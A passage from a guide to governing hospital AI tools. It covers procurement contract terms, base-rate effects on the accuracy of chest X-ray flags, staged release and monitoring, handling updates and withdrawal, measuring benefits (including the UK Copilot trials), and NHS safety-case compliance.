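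Written tenders are a poor substitute for a test like this. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) examines a £21 million NHS England programme across 66 trusts, using 51 interviews, 57 observations and 166 documents. Some people choosing products felt they could not tell the bids apart. Others had too much technical paperwork to read, and the diagrams of how a product would connect often did not match local IT systems. They thought a demonstration on their own systems would have helped.

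M-25-22, the US federal guidance on buying AI and a companion to M-25-21, tells agencies to test products before awarding a contract. An independent evaluation should use data that resembles what the system will handle in use and that the supplier has not had access to. A supplier with access could tune its product to the test, perhaps without meaning to.

The contract also has to cover what happens after the purchase. The periods below are suggestions:

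| Subject | What the contract should require | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Thirty days' notice of any change to the model, threshold or output, and the right to stay on the old version for 90 days; urgent security fixes can be quicker | A change that nobody at the hospital has tested |
| Test access | A separate copy of each new version, with permission to test it and share the results | Testing on live patients |
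| Incident notice | A warning within one working day of any fault that could harm patients, including one found by another customer | Hospitals discovering the same fault one by one |
| Data | No training on the hospital's data without written agreement; the hospital may share the tool's outputs with other health bodies | Losing control of patient data, or being unable to compare results |
| Records | Every output stored with its version and threshold for as long as the hospital keeps the image | An investigation with nothing to investigate |
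| Ending the contract | Export of all records in a usable form, and six months' help | Keeping a poor product because leaving is too hard |

Terms like these take time to negotiate. In the NHS programme, NHS England expected contracts by November 2023, but the three trust networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied in depth signed between March and September 2024. By June 2025 the software was live in 43 of the 66 trusts. Buying under an existing contract is quicker, but the buyer may have to accept its terms. The hospital should insist on the full list for high-tier systems, but ask only for the data and update terms when buying software to reorder stationery.

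### The lessons that US agencies did not record

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines 13 purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. Several ran into problems because the contracts lacked the right terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, and then could not require the supplier to test it after the award. FEMA also could not share another tool's damage assessments with state and federal partners, because it had not obtained the rights to do so. A GSA supplier added a chatbot to maintenance software without being asked.

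None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. Veterans Affairs retired a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in survey responses, because it was not enough of an improvement to justify the cost. Officials did not record any lessons from it, although the department was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that the damage tool was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not document these problems. FEMA then kept the supplier for another year, so colleagues elsewhere could have relied on the tool without knowing its weaknesses. FEMA has since retired the tool.

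Officials said that their departments' policies did not require them to record lessons. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change this. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. But officials at every agency said they had to figure out on their own how to buy AI.

The hospital can require a one-page record within a month of any purchase, rejection or withdrawal. It should state what the hospital expected, what happened, and which contract term helped or was missing. The record is most important for rejected products, because there may be no other account of why the hospital turned them down. Buyers should also have to read the relevant records before they write the next tender.

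### Why most flags are wrong

A supplier could truthfully report that half of the cases its tool flagged were cancer, while a hospital using the same software, working equally well, finds that only one in twelve are. This happens when cancer is more common in the supplier's test images than in the hospital's. Researchers often include extra cancers in a test set because they would otherwise need a huge number of images to get enough of them.

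| | Research set | The hospital in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Images that show cancer | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Right flags (90% of those) | 900 | 900 |
| Images without cancer | 9,000 | 99,000 |
| Wrong flags (10% of those) | 900 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 8.3% |

The tool finds the same 900 cancers in both columns, but the hospital has 11 times as many healthy images that could set off a false alarm. At London's cancer rate of 0.38%, only about 3% of flags would be correct.

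The hospital would get about 30 flags a day, two or three of them cancers. If it took nearly all its X-rays on weekdays, it would get about 42 flags each weekday. Spending two extra minutes on each flag would take 360 hours a year, nearly a quarter of a full-time post. Follow-up scans could be a larger burden. If cautious radiologists sent even a tenth of the false alarms for a CT scan, the hospital would have to scan 990 more patients a year.

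False alarms also make radiologists less attentive. A radiologist who opens 20 flagged images in a shift has an 18% chance of finding no cancer in any of them. With the research set, the chance would be about one in a million. Woznitza and colleagues warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which readers stop trusting the software. In their trial, the software and the radiology report disagreed about at least one finding, not necessarily cancer, on 30% of X-rays. Reviewers saw nothing that needed action in 21,511 of the 26,505 disagreements they checked. Staff said they learned to dismiss most false alarms quickly, which saves time, but dismissing alarms could become a habit.

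The hospital can choose how many flags it gets. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, compared three settings of a commercial product in Greater Manchester. It can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and the user decides which of them should move an image up the queue. The team used X-rays from 1,282 patients with known cancers and 13,802 ordinary X-rays from seven trusts. This is what its results would mean for 100,000 images with 1,000 cancers:

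| Abnormalities that trigger a flag | Flags a year | Flags a day | Cancers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10,800 | 30 | 908 | 8.4% |
| 32 | 21,640 | 59 | 959 | 4.4% |
| 41 | 37,920 | 104 | 973 | 2.6% |

Increasing the number of abnormalities from 18 to 32 would flag 51 more cancers, with about 210 extra flags for each additional cancer. Increasing it from 32 to 41 would flag only 14 more, with nearly 1,200 extra flags for each. The Manchester clinicians chose 32. A department with too few radiologists might reasonably choose 18, because flags are useful only if someone has time to open the images.

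These figures probably overstate how well the product performs. The team left out cancers that the original radiologist had missed and, instead of following up each patient, assumed that 1% of the ordinary X-rays showed cancer. Some of the team work for the companies that supply the software. Even so, the first row is almost identical to the hospital's own calculation, which suggests that one correct flag in 12 is realistic for a good tool.

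### Releasing the tool in stages

In *silent running*, also called shadow mode, the tool analyses new images in the real setting but nobody treating patients sees its output. The hospital finds out whether the tool copes with real images without letting it influence care. Methods vary a great deal, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which summarises a worldwide review and reports a lack of clear guidelines. The hospital therefore has to set its own criteria, and should do so before it sees any results:

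| Stage | Who sees the output | Move on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running, 8 weeks | The project team | The tool flags between 8.5% and 13% of images every week, and 99% of results arrive before a radiologist opens the image | A result goes to the wrong patient's record, or the output reaches staff who are treating patients |
| Limited use, 12 weeks | Four radiologists on weekday shifts | They read every flagged image the same day, and their first readings take as long as before | Flagged images wait overnight twice in a week, or the tool may have contributed to serious harm |
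| Wider use, one shift at a time, nights last | All radiologists | Each new shift meets the same conditions for a month | The tool meets any condition for switching it off under the monitoring rule |

Eight weeks of silent running would cover about 15,400 images and 1,660 flags. That is enough to show whether the share of flagged images is right, but the sample would include only about 150 cancers, and doctors would not have confirmed all of them by the end. The hospital should measure the detection rate on past images instead, as the Manchester team did. The Manchester team also included its shadow-mode results in the safety case that DCB0160 requires.

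If the flags would help radiologists find 90 more cancers a year, as the safety team assumed, eight weeks of silent running would mean about 14 missed cancers, as would any other delay of that length. It would be hard to defend leaving those flags unread. The hospital could ask a radiologist on the project team to look at each flagged image once the ordinary report is finished, and to contact the patient's doctor about anything missed. At two minutes an image, that would take just over 50 hours. The trial would no longer be completely silent, so the research ethics committee should approve the arrangement first.

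Limited use shows whether people can work with the tool, but it is weak evidence about rare harm. If the four radiologists read a fifth of the images for 12 weeks, they will see about 46 cancers, and the tool will fail to flag four or five of them. Even if the radiologists overlooked two of those because they relied on the tool, nobody could distinguish that from chance. The department should treat 12 weeks with no apparent problems as permission to continue carefully, and keep the other evidence in the safety case under review.

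### What to measure after release

The monitoring rule already gives the lead radiographer a weekly count of flags and a quarterly count of missed cancers. A few more measures would help, because they show different problems at different speeds:

| Measure | How soon a problem might show | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Images that the tool rejects or cannot process | The same day | A new scanner, a wrongly labelled machine or a network fault |
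| Share of images flagged | About a week | A different threshold, model or mix of patients |
| Flags that radiologists dismiss | About a month | More false alarms, or less careful reading |
| Cancers that the tool did not flag | Three to six months | Worse detection |
| All of these by scanner, age, sex and ethnic group | Longer, since each group is smaller | A fault that affects only some patients |

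Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms about the tool itself. If the hospital tracks 20 measures, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by luck in a given period, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The owner should set wider limits for measures that only prompt a closer look, and decide in advance which measures would justify switching the tool off.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system that automates much of this. They ran 1,462 past X-rays from two NHS trusts through two commercial products, and tracked unusual images, changes in what the software reported, and how often readers accepted its output. At one trust, the system flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, mostly because of real problems such as poor positioning. At the other, readers agreed with the software more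 often over the weeks, which could mean over-reliance or well-founded trust. The study was a simulation, and some of its authors work for the company that makes the system.

The system kept its raw data for only 30 days, and nobody at the second trust extracted it in time, so two of the three kinds of monitoring have results from only one trust. A hospital investigating a missed cancer two years later would have the same problem. Hospitals should therefore keep monitoring data for as long as they keep the images.

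Monitoring also fails when it is nobody's job. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions monitored their models ad hoc. A senior doctor at a large academic medical centre recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The clinical safety officer can test whether anyone is watching by planting a fault, such as a week of false figures in the flag count, and timing how long the owner takes to ring.

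### Incidents and updates

Staff may notice problems that counts would not reveal, such as a flag that appears on the previous patient's image. The hospital's incident form should record whether AI was involved, along with the image number, version and threshold. But incident reports cannot replace monitoring, because a radiologist cannot report a missed cancer they never learn about. People also typically report few problems with medical devices, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

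After a serious incident, the radiologist on duty switches the tool off, and the IT team preserves the records before anyone tries to fix the fault. The clinical safety officer tells the supplier, or the in-house developers, and works out which other patients the fault could have affected. Finding a fault quickly protects patients and saves money. Suppose an error stopped the tool from flagging some cancers for two weeks. About 3,400 unflagged images would need a second reading, which would take 114 hours at two minutes each. If nobody noticed the error for three months, the second reading would take nearly 750 hours.

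Updates deserve as much scrutiny as faults. *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (Khozam, 2025), an opinion piece by an NHS pharmacist, warns that background upgrades can change a system's behaviour without any clinician knowing. The LungIMPACT researchers avoided this by using the same software version throughout the trial. A hospital can't do that for ever, because old software develops security holes and new versions may be better.

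The hospital can run the old and new versions on the same past images before it accepts an update. Suppose the old version of the X-ray tool flags 900 of last year's 1,000 cancers and the new one flags 905. That net gain of five could mean that the new version found 40 cancers the old one missed, but missed 35 that the old one found. A radiologist should look at those 35. If most came from one scanner, the hospital should refuse the update or keep that scanner on the old version. The team should also count flags on several thousand ordinary images, because a new version can find more cancers by flagging more images overall.

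The organisation should run the same check when it installs a new scanner, or changes the threshold or the image display software, even if the model has not changed. If a security fix cannot wait, the IT team can install it immediately and run the comparison that day, keeping the tool's output hidden until the results are in.

If an update changes how many cancers the system misses, the change can take months to show in the count. In the LungIMPACT trial, half the patients with cancer waited more than about 45 days between X-ray and diagnosis, and a quarter waited about three months or longer. If the hospital installed an update on 1 March, most of the cancers doctors confirmed that month would be in patients whose X-rays the old version had read. The lead radiographer should therefore group the cancers by the version that read the X-ray. Otherwise, a bad update could look safe throughout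 the spring.

### Withdrawing a system

Switching the tool off is one of several possible responses. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting and withdrawing a system, depending on the risk. If the X-ray tool did badly on images from one scanner, the hospital could block those images and keep using the tool on the rest.

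The hospital should withdraw the tool permanently if the developers cannot fix a serious fault by an agreed date, if nobody is left to maintain or monitor it, or if it no longer does better than radiologists alone. Hospitals have published very little about withdrawing AI tools permanently. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a review of AI used in running hospitals, found direct evidence of permanent withdrawal in only one case. It recommends that, before expanding a system, hospitals consider how they would stop using it.

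The department could work without the X-ray tool for one planned day each quarter. If the radiologists struggle, the hospital depends on the tool more than it assumed in its safety case. When the hospital retires the tool, the IT team should remove its access to live systems, tell everyone who used it, and store a working copy for later investigations.

### What one hospital cannot see alone

The hospital confirms about 83 lung cancers a month. If the tool really flags 90% of them, the usual formula gives the margin of error for one month's measured rate, at 95% confidence:

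1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 83) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

The measured rate could therefore fall to 84% or rise to 96% without any change in the tool. The smaller hospital confirms only eight cancers a month, so its margin is about 20 points. The formula is crude for so few cases, since the range would go past 100%, but a single missed cancer would still move that hospital's rate by 12.5 points.

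Copying the larger hospital's monitoring rule would not help the smaller hospital. With 24 cancers a quarter, the trigger of a 14% miss rate would go off by chance in about 21% of quarters, compared with 2% at the larger hospital. If the tool's true miss rate doubled to 20%, the smaller hospital would fail to detect the change in about one quarter in four. Waiting longer reduces the margin of error only slowly, because halving it takes four times as many cancers. The five LungIMPACT trusts together averaged 32 cancers a month among the patients in the trial, so a month's cases would give a margin of about ten points.

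This is a strong argument for pooling the figures nationally. If 100 hospitals of the smaller size combined their counts, the monthly margin would shrink to about two percentage points, so a faulty update that reduced detection from 90% to 85% everywhere would stand out. Such a fault could affect many hospitals at once because they may share a supplier. In the ten NHS networks studied by Ramsay and colleagues, only two of the 16 bidders won contracts.

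A pooled figure can hide a local failure, though. If ten small hospitals combined their results and the tool's detection rate at one of them fell to 50%, the overall rate would fall only to 86%, well within the margin for a single month. Each hospital still needs its own daily and weekly measures, which do not depend on waiting for cancers. Nash and colleagues also want both local and national systems for tracking adverse events.

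Hospitals can pool their results without sending patients' images anywhere. In the system that Luis and colleagues tested, each trust processed its own data and shared only summary figures. The hospitals would have to agree on what counts as a missed cancer, and report the AI tool's version and threshold and the type of scanner with every count. Nobody has yet shown that such a scheme prevents harm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, found that the strongest evidence on live monitoring came from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology.

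The two hospitals could start by sharing their counts. The smaller one's margin would fall from about 20 points to 6, as long as the tool worked equally well at both. The larger one's would fall only from 6.5 points to 6.2. Large hospitals hold most of the data and gain least from a small pool, so a national body will probably have to require them to take part.

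## Measuring whether the benefits arrive

Counting missed cancers shows whether the X-ray tool still works as well as it did, but not whether the hospital is better off for having it. To find that out, somebody has to write down what the tool should improve, measure how things stood without it, and check later whether they have improved.

### Setting up the measurement

Government Project Delivery, which issues guidance for people who run UK government projects, sets out the steps in its *Teal Book*. A team starts by stating each benefit in a form that someone can measure, and links it to the change that should produce it. "Improves efficiency" fails on both counts. The radiology department hopes for two benefits, and the links look like this:

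- The tool flags an image, the radiologist looks again, and the hospital finds a cancer that it would have missed.
- The tool does not flag an image, the radiologist spends less time on it, and the department gets some hours back.

The team then measures the starting point before any work begins, because people's memories of how long a job used to take are a poor substitute. Government Project Delivery's *Benefits management in government* describes a social care project that observed and interviewed staff to get a baseline for the time digital patient records would save. The hospital could time 400 X-ray readings before it installs the tool and 400 afterwards. If reading times have a standard deviation of two minutes, each average will be accurate to about 12 seconds and the difference between them to about 17 seconds. The samples should cover several radiologists, since one of them may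 be unusually quick.

Each benefit also needs a named owner with enough authority to secure it. The head of radiology should be responsible for the hours, because the improvement office can collect figures but can't change the rota. The owner keeps this role after the project team disbands, when most of the benefits are still to come.

A before-and-after measurement cannot show what caused a change. Readings might get faster in the spring because the department bought better screens. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the government's guidance on evaluation, therefore treats tracking a benefit and finding its cause as separate jobs. Finding the cause requires an estimate of what would have happened without the tool.

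The hospital could get one by switching the tool on and off on randomly chosen days. Three months would be plenty to measure reading times, but measuring cancer detection would take longer. If radiologists find 92.5% of cancers with the tool and 85% without it, as the safety team assumed, a year's trial would show a gain of 7.5 percentage points, give or take four. After three months the margin would be nearly eight points, larger than the gain. But if the tool works as hoped, keeping it off on half the days for a year would leave about 37 more cancers unfound than using it every day. The hospital should agree beforehand to stop early if the answer becomes clear, and should get research ethics approval. It also has to plan the trial before the launch, because once every radiologist relies on the tool there will be nobody left to compare them with. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact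 Evaluation of AI Interventions* likewise advises teams to think about evaluation as early as possible.

Harms and costs go in the same record as the gains. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Guide for Effective Benefits Management in Major Projects* (2017) calls negative consequences "disbenefits" and wants teams to measure them in the same way, although it admits that teams are often reluctant to mention them. The hospital's entries might look like this:

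| | Extra cancers found | Radiologists' time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | About 75 a year | Two minutes on each unflagged image |
| Starting point | Share of cancers that radiologists find alone | Average time for 400 readings |
| Owner | Lead consultant for lung imaging | Head of radiology |
| Comparison | Days with and without the tool | The same |
| Harm to count beside it | Scans of healthy patients after false alarms | Cancers overlooked on unflagged images |
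| First full review | 12 months | 3 months |

### Time, money and better care

Saving time does not by itself save money. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority calls a benefit *cash-releasing* if it directly reduces a budget, and *non-cash-releasing* if it makes a department more efficient without necessarily reducing what it spends.

Suppose the tool saves the hospital's 20 radiologists a total of 1,278 hours a year. That is 80% of a full-time post, but the hospital can't cut a post because each radiologist saves only about 74 minutes a week. It could save money by having the radiologists read images that it now pays an outside company to read, and then cutting that contract. If they used the time to report urgent scans sooner, patients might benefit but the budget would stay the same. If they spent it on email, the hospital would gain very little. The head of radiology should choose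 one use before the launch, because otherwise the hospital could count the same hours as both a financial saving and better care.

Health workers seem to notice these differences. BMJ Group's *Digital health promise not yet realised, says BMJ Future Health Commission report* describes a survey of more than 300 of them in Northern Europe. While 80% said digital tools had enabled better care, only 38% said the technology had reduced clinical workload and 44% said it had helped to lower costs. These are opinions about digital technology in general, and the firm that ran the survey with BMJ Group sells assurance services. Still, they are a reason not to assume that one kind of benefit brings the others.

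### Three trials of the same assistant

Much of the evidence that office AI saves time comes from asking the people who use it. Three UK government evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, reached different results. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 12 organisations. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared users with colleagues who had no licence. The Department for Business and Trade (2025) asked its users to keep diaries. Both departments were among the 12 organisations, so the three evaluations are not fully independent.

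| | Government Digital Service | Work and Pensions | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Who replied | 7,115 users | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 300 users |
| Source of the time figures | Users' estimates | Users' and non-users' own reports | Users' diaries, plus a few timed tasks |
| Result | 26 minutes saved a day | 19 minutes saved a day | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task |

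The 26 minutes came from a survey question that offered ranges of time. Analysts took the middle of each range and counted the highest answer as an hour. Over a working year this would come to 13 days, but nobody timed the work to check the estimates, and there was no comparison group.

The Department for Work and Pensions had a better design. Its analysts fixed their plan before collecting data and adjusted for differences in age, grade and type of job. But the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured a baseline. The estimated saving was 10 minutes before any adjustment and 19 once the analysts adjusted for interest in AI. The department suggests that enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving. That is possible, but the surveys took place near the end of the trial, when months of using Copilot could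 already have changed people's interest in AI. Adjusting for something the tool itself has changed can distort the result.

It is not even clear what the 19-minute figure measures. The department estimated a saving of 26 minutes on searching for information alone, so the 19 minutes appears to be an average across eight tasks, not a daily total. Multiplying it by eight gives more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. Using either figure in a business case would be unwise.

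The Department for Business and Trade asked whether people used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it, which the others' headline figures leave out. If the answer to either question was no, the department counted the time as lost. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. Scheduling lost 0.6 hours per task, although that figure is based on only 14 diary entries. In the cross-government survey, users thought they saved nine minutes on tasks like scheduling meetings.

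The department also watched six users and five non-users at work. Writing an email with Copilot saved about 12 minutes according to the diaries, but 13 seconds when timed. Users summarised reports more accurately than non-users, and in under 13 minutes compared with nearly 42. They took four and a half minutes longer to analyse data, however, and were less accurate. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while non-users scored 5. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results. The department concluded that bias had little effect on its diary figures, which is hard to reconcile with the results for slides and data analysis.

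How people used the time is just as uncertain. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those asked said they spent it on other work. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity, though this was not one of its main aims and it collected little data on it. None of the three set out to measure whether the public got a faster or better service.

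The hospital should therefore evaluate its discharge-letter assistant by timing a sample of letters from the first draft to the doctor's signature, including corrections, and counting the serious errors in them. It should also check whether GPs receive the letters sooner. A satisfaction survey is still worth doing, because staff will abandon a tool they dislike, but it can't replace those measurements.

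### The X-ray tool's hours

The hospital can use the same approach to estimate what the X-ray tool might save. In this estimate, the false alarms are the ones the tool would raise in a year at this hospital's cancer rate.

| Item | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Faster reading of unflagged images | 89,200 × 2 minutes | +2,973 |
| Extra time on false alarms | 9,900 × 3 minutes | −495 |
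| Assurance and monitoring | Fixed allowance | −1,200 |
| **Net gain** | | **+1,278** |

All the times in this table are assumptions. The two-minute saving matters most, and it is impossible if radiologists already read a clear X-ray in less than two minutes. The three minutes allow for a second look and a note of why the radiologist dismissed the flag. The 1,200 hours are a generous allowance for testing, training, monitoring and checking updates. The calculation leaves out any follow-up scans and the extra time spent on the 900 correct flags, which would add 45 hours at three minutes each.

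It also assumes that radiologists use the tool for every reading. If they use it for only 60%, both the saving and the false alarms shrink, but the cost of assurance does not:

0.6 × (2,973 − 495) − 1,200 = 287 hours

The gain disappears if radiologists use the tool for only about 48% of readings (1,200 divided by 2,478). At full use, it disappears if they save 68 seconds on each unflagged image instead of two minutes. Smaller shortfalls in both could also erase it. If radiologists saved 90 seconds on each unflagged image and used the tool for 60% of readings, the hospital would lose 159 hours a year.

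An estimate of 60% use is not especially pessimistic. About 80% of licence holders in the cross-government trial counted as active users, but that required only one interaction in 30 days. In PowerPoint, the share of active users never rose above 24%. The hospital should count readings in which the radiologist opened the tool's output, since a login is very weak evidence of use.

A business case should therefore give a range, here from a loss of 159 hours to a gain of 1,278, and the conditions that would lead to each end. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority found that early business cases for major projects typically overestimate benefits and underestimate costs. The staff who save time are also not the ones who do most of the extra work. Radiologists would save 2,478 hours, while safety officers, IT staff and the lead radiographer would do much of the 1,200 hours of extra work. If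 they aren't given time for it, the monitoring will stop, and the net gain will appear larger because those hours will no longer be subtracted.

### Why safety and benefits belong in one review

Radiologists save nearly all of these hours by spending less time on images that the tool has not flagged. This is also the tool's most serious hazard, and the safety team estimates that it leads radiologists to overlook 15 cancers a year. An improvement office that measured only the hours saved would record a success and might look for ways to save more.

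The safety team's control worsens the conflict by hiding the output during the first reading, so radiologists no longer know which images are unflagged while they read them. They might save a little time on rechecking when the tool agrees with them, but most of the 2,973-hour saving would be lost. Without any saving, the tool would add 1,695 hours a year to the hospital's workload.

The tool could still be worth having, even though it saves no time. If radiologists find 90 more cancers among the flagged images and miss two more among the rest, the hospital gains 88, each taking about 19 hours. The *Magenta Book* suggests comparing an intervention with other ways to achieve the same thing, such as having a second radiologist read some of the images. If a full reading takes four minutes, 1,695 hours would be enough to read about 25,400 of them again. Radiologists working alone miss 150 cancers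 a year, so about 38 of those would be among the images read twice. If the second reader caught half, the hospital would find 19 more. On these rough figures, the tool is a much better use of the time.

Separate reviews could miss all this. The improvement office could approve the tool because it saves 1,278 hours, and the clinical safety officer could approve it because the output stays hidden. Each would be right about the version they had in mind, but the hospital can't save those hours while the output stays hidden.

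The size of the benefit also affects how much risk is acceptable. The medical director accepted a remaining risk of about two overlooked cancers a year, possibly up to 11. That was reasonable in return for 88 found, but if the tool finds no extra cancers and saves no time, even one overlooked cancer is unjustified. Government Project Delivery advises in its workbook for practitioners that a change with no clear benefits should not normally go ahead. That advice is about public money, but the reasoning is at least as strong when a patient could be harmed.

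Taken literally, this would rule out every pilot, since nobody can demonstrate a benefit before trying the tool. What the hospital expects to learn can justify a small risk in a small, short pilot, but routine use needs a demonstrated benefit. A large benefit does not excuse a hazard that the hospital could easily remove, such as the one from portable images.

### When benefit owners push against safeguards

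There is a good argument for keeping the two reviews separate. The head of radiology has promised 1,278 hours, and hiding the output makes that promise harder to keep. In a joint meeting, the lost hours are certain and appear in every monthly report, while the harm is an estimate that might turn out to be two patients or none. A safety officer who has just heard how short-staffed the night shift is may agree to show the output "for routine cases". An officer who had never seen the benefit figures would have less reason to agree.

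But the head of radiology can lobby for the change without a joint meeting, and in private nobody has to compare the hours saved with the cancers missed. A better protection is to share the evidence and keep the decisions separate. The benefit owner should have no say in the risk rating, and the clinical safety officer should keep the power to stop the tool. The hospital should calculate the expected benefit with every safeguard switched on, so that nobody promises savings that depend on removing one. If the head of radiology later asks to show the output earlier, the hospital should reopen the safety case and run a new test of how many cancers radiologists find when the tool has not flagged them.

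The benefit owner should also be accountable for the harm. If the head of radiology has to report time saved together with the cancers missed on unflagged images, they have less reason to encourage people to skim. The count of missed cancers comes months after the figure for time saved, so the hospital should treat any early time saving as provisional.

Somebody independent should challenge the estimates before anyone promises them. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority describes a programme at HMRC, the UK tax authority, in which a panel of analysts and business owners, called a "Star Chamber", tested each project's figures. The programme then delivered the agreed benefits to plan. That is encouraging, though part of the reason may be that the panel had agreed to easier targets. A hospital panel should include a radiologist from outside the project, who would know whether two minutes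 an image is plausible.

These answers depend on the safety officer's independence. If the chief executive has already counted the 1,278 saved hours in next year's budget, both people in the room work for someone who needs that saving. The board should therefore see the benefit and harm figures together before it sets the budget.

### Deciding whether to continue

Government Project Delivery recommends a review of benefits 6 to 12 months after a system goes into operation, and suggests repeating it before a service contract ends. For the X-ray tool, the result should lead to a decision that the hospital has written down in advance:

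| What the review finds | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| More cancers found, but no time saved | Keeps the tool if no better use of the hours is available, and stops promising a time saving |
| Time saved, with no fall in cancers found on unflagged images | Keeps the tool and moves the hours to the agreed use |
| Time saved, but more cancers overlooked on unflagged images | Keeps the output hidden during the first reading, or restores that safeguard, and stops counting the hours |
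| Neither benefit | Switches the tool off, unless one dated change could plausibly fix it |

The last decision is the hardest, because by then people have spent two years on the project. The workbook warns against continuing just because money has already been spent. The hospital cannot recover last year's 1,200 hours of assurance whatever it decides, so only next year's costs and benefits should count.

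Radiologists may be avoiding the tool because it performs badly on their patients. If they open it for 45% of readings, a manager who knows that the break-even point is 48% will want to increase use. But if poor performance is the reason for low use, a usage target would improve the hospital's figures while making care worse. The head of radiology should ask the people who have stopped using the tool why they stopped before encouraging anyone to use it more.

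## Checking whether the standards are followed across the institution

The hospital now has a rulebook, named officers, a register and a monitored X-ray tool, but its chief executive still doesn't know whether staff follow the rules for the other 119 systems. Asking each department would be quick, but most would probably say they follow them. NHS organisations in England had worked under two national safety standards for years before outside researchers counted how many of their systems had the required documents.

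### The count in England's health service

In February and March 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. They asked how many digital systems each one used, and how many of those had a safety case from the manufacturer (DCB0129), from the organisation using the system (DCB0160), or both. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of them reported a total of 14,747 deployments. A product that 50 trusts use counts as 50 deployments, because each trust has to assess it in its own setting.

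| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments | Count behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Both (fully assured) | 17.3% | 1,612 of 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 746 of 8,560 |
| Deploying organisation's only | 4.6% | 415 of 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 5,982 of 8,536 |

Many organisations gave a total but could not answer every question about safety cases, so each percentage comes from a different subset and the percentages add up to slightly more than 100%. The researchers counted 5,982 systems without documented assurance, then extrapolated to all 14,747 deployments to reach their headline figure of more than 10,000. The extrapolation is reasonable, since organisations that could not answer are unlikely to keep better records than those that could.

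The median organisation had fully assured 25.6% of its systems, compared with 17.3% of systems overall. The median is higher because it gives small organisations the same weight as large ones. Suppose a small organisation has assured two of its four systems and a large trust 30 of its 300. Their average rate is 30%, but only 32 of the 304 systems, or 10.5%, are assured.

The number of systems per trust ranged from 3 to 1,115. Size explains some of this, but organisations also disagreed about what to count. One said that only its five core patient record systems fell under the standards. An organisation that lists five well-documented systems can report 100% compliance and make one that lists everything it uses look negligent. The hospital should check a department's list against the register before praising its compliance rate.

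Thirteen organisations reported that all their systems were fully assured, and 16 reported that none were. One of the fully compliant trusts had 50 systems, so Oskrochi and colleagues are right to conclude that organisations of that size can comply. However, eight of the 13 were integrated care boards, and the median board had only three systems.

The study covers digital systems in general, so it cannot show whether AI systems do better or worse than others. The organisations reported on themselves, and nobody judged the quality of the safety cases, some of which may be lightly edited templates. But "no documented assurance" may sometimes mean that the documents exist and were poorly filed. One organisation said that suppliers should provide the DCB0129 documents by default but that it did not record them. The difference matters little to the hospital, because its clinical safety officer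 can't use documents that nobody can find.

### The dispute over old systems

Some of the unassessed software is old. In October 2024, a council of clinical safety officers from Digital Health Networks, a professional network, argued that systems that have run for many years without trouble probably carry less clinical risk. Some trusts work on a similar principle. One told the researchers that it reviews old systems only after a serious incident or further development. Another began its safety work in 2022 and decided to cover only new systems and upgrades.

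Oskrochi and colleagues reject this. They think it very unlikely that software installed since 2012 has had no updates, and an update should lead to a review. They also list faults that went undiscovered or uncorrected for years. Problems with the national breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women. An error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke, lasted seven years and affected at least 260,000 people.

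Years of trouble-free use are good evidence that a system has no faults somebody would notice, such as showing the wrong patient's name, but poor evidence that its risk scores aren't slightly too low, because such scores still look plausible to the patient and the doctor. For each old system, the hospital can ask who would notice a mistake and how soon. A nurse would correct a faulty bed list within the hour, but a woman whom the software fails to invite to screening may not know she should have been invited. Asking this about all 80 unassessed systems would take 20 hours, at 15 minutes each, and the answers would help the safety officers decide which to assess first.

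### Six ways to check

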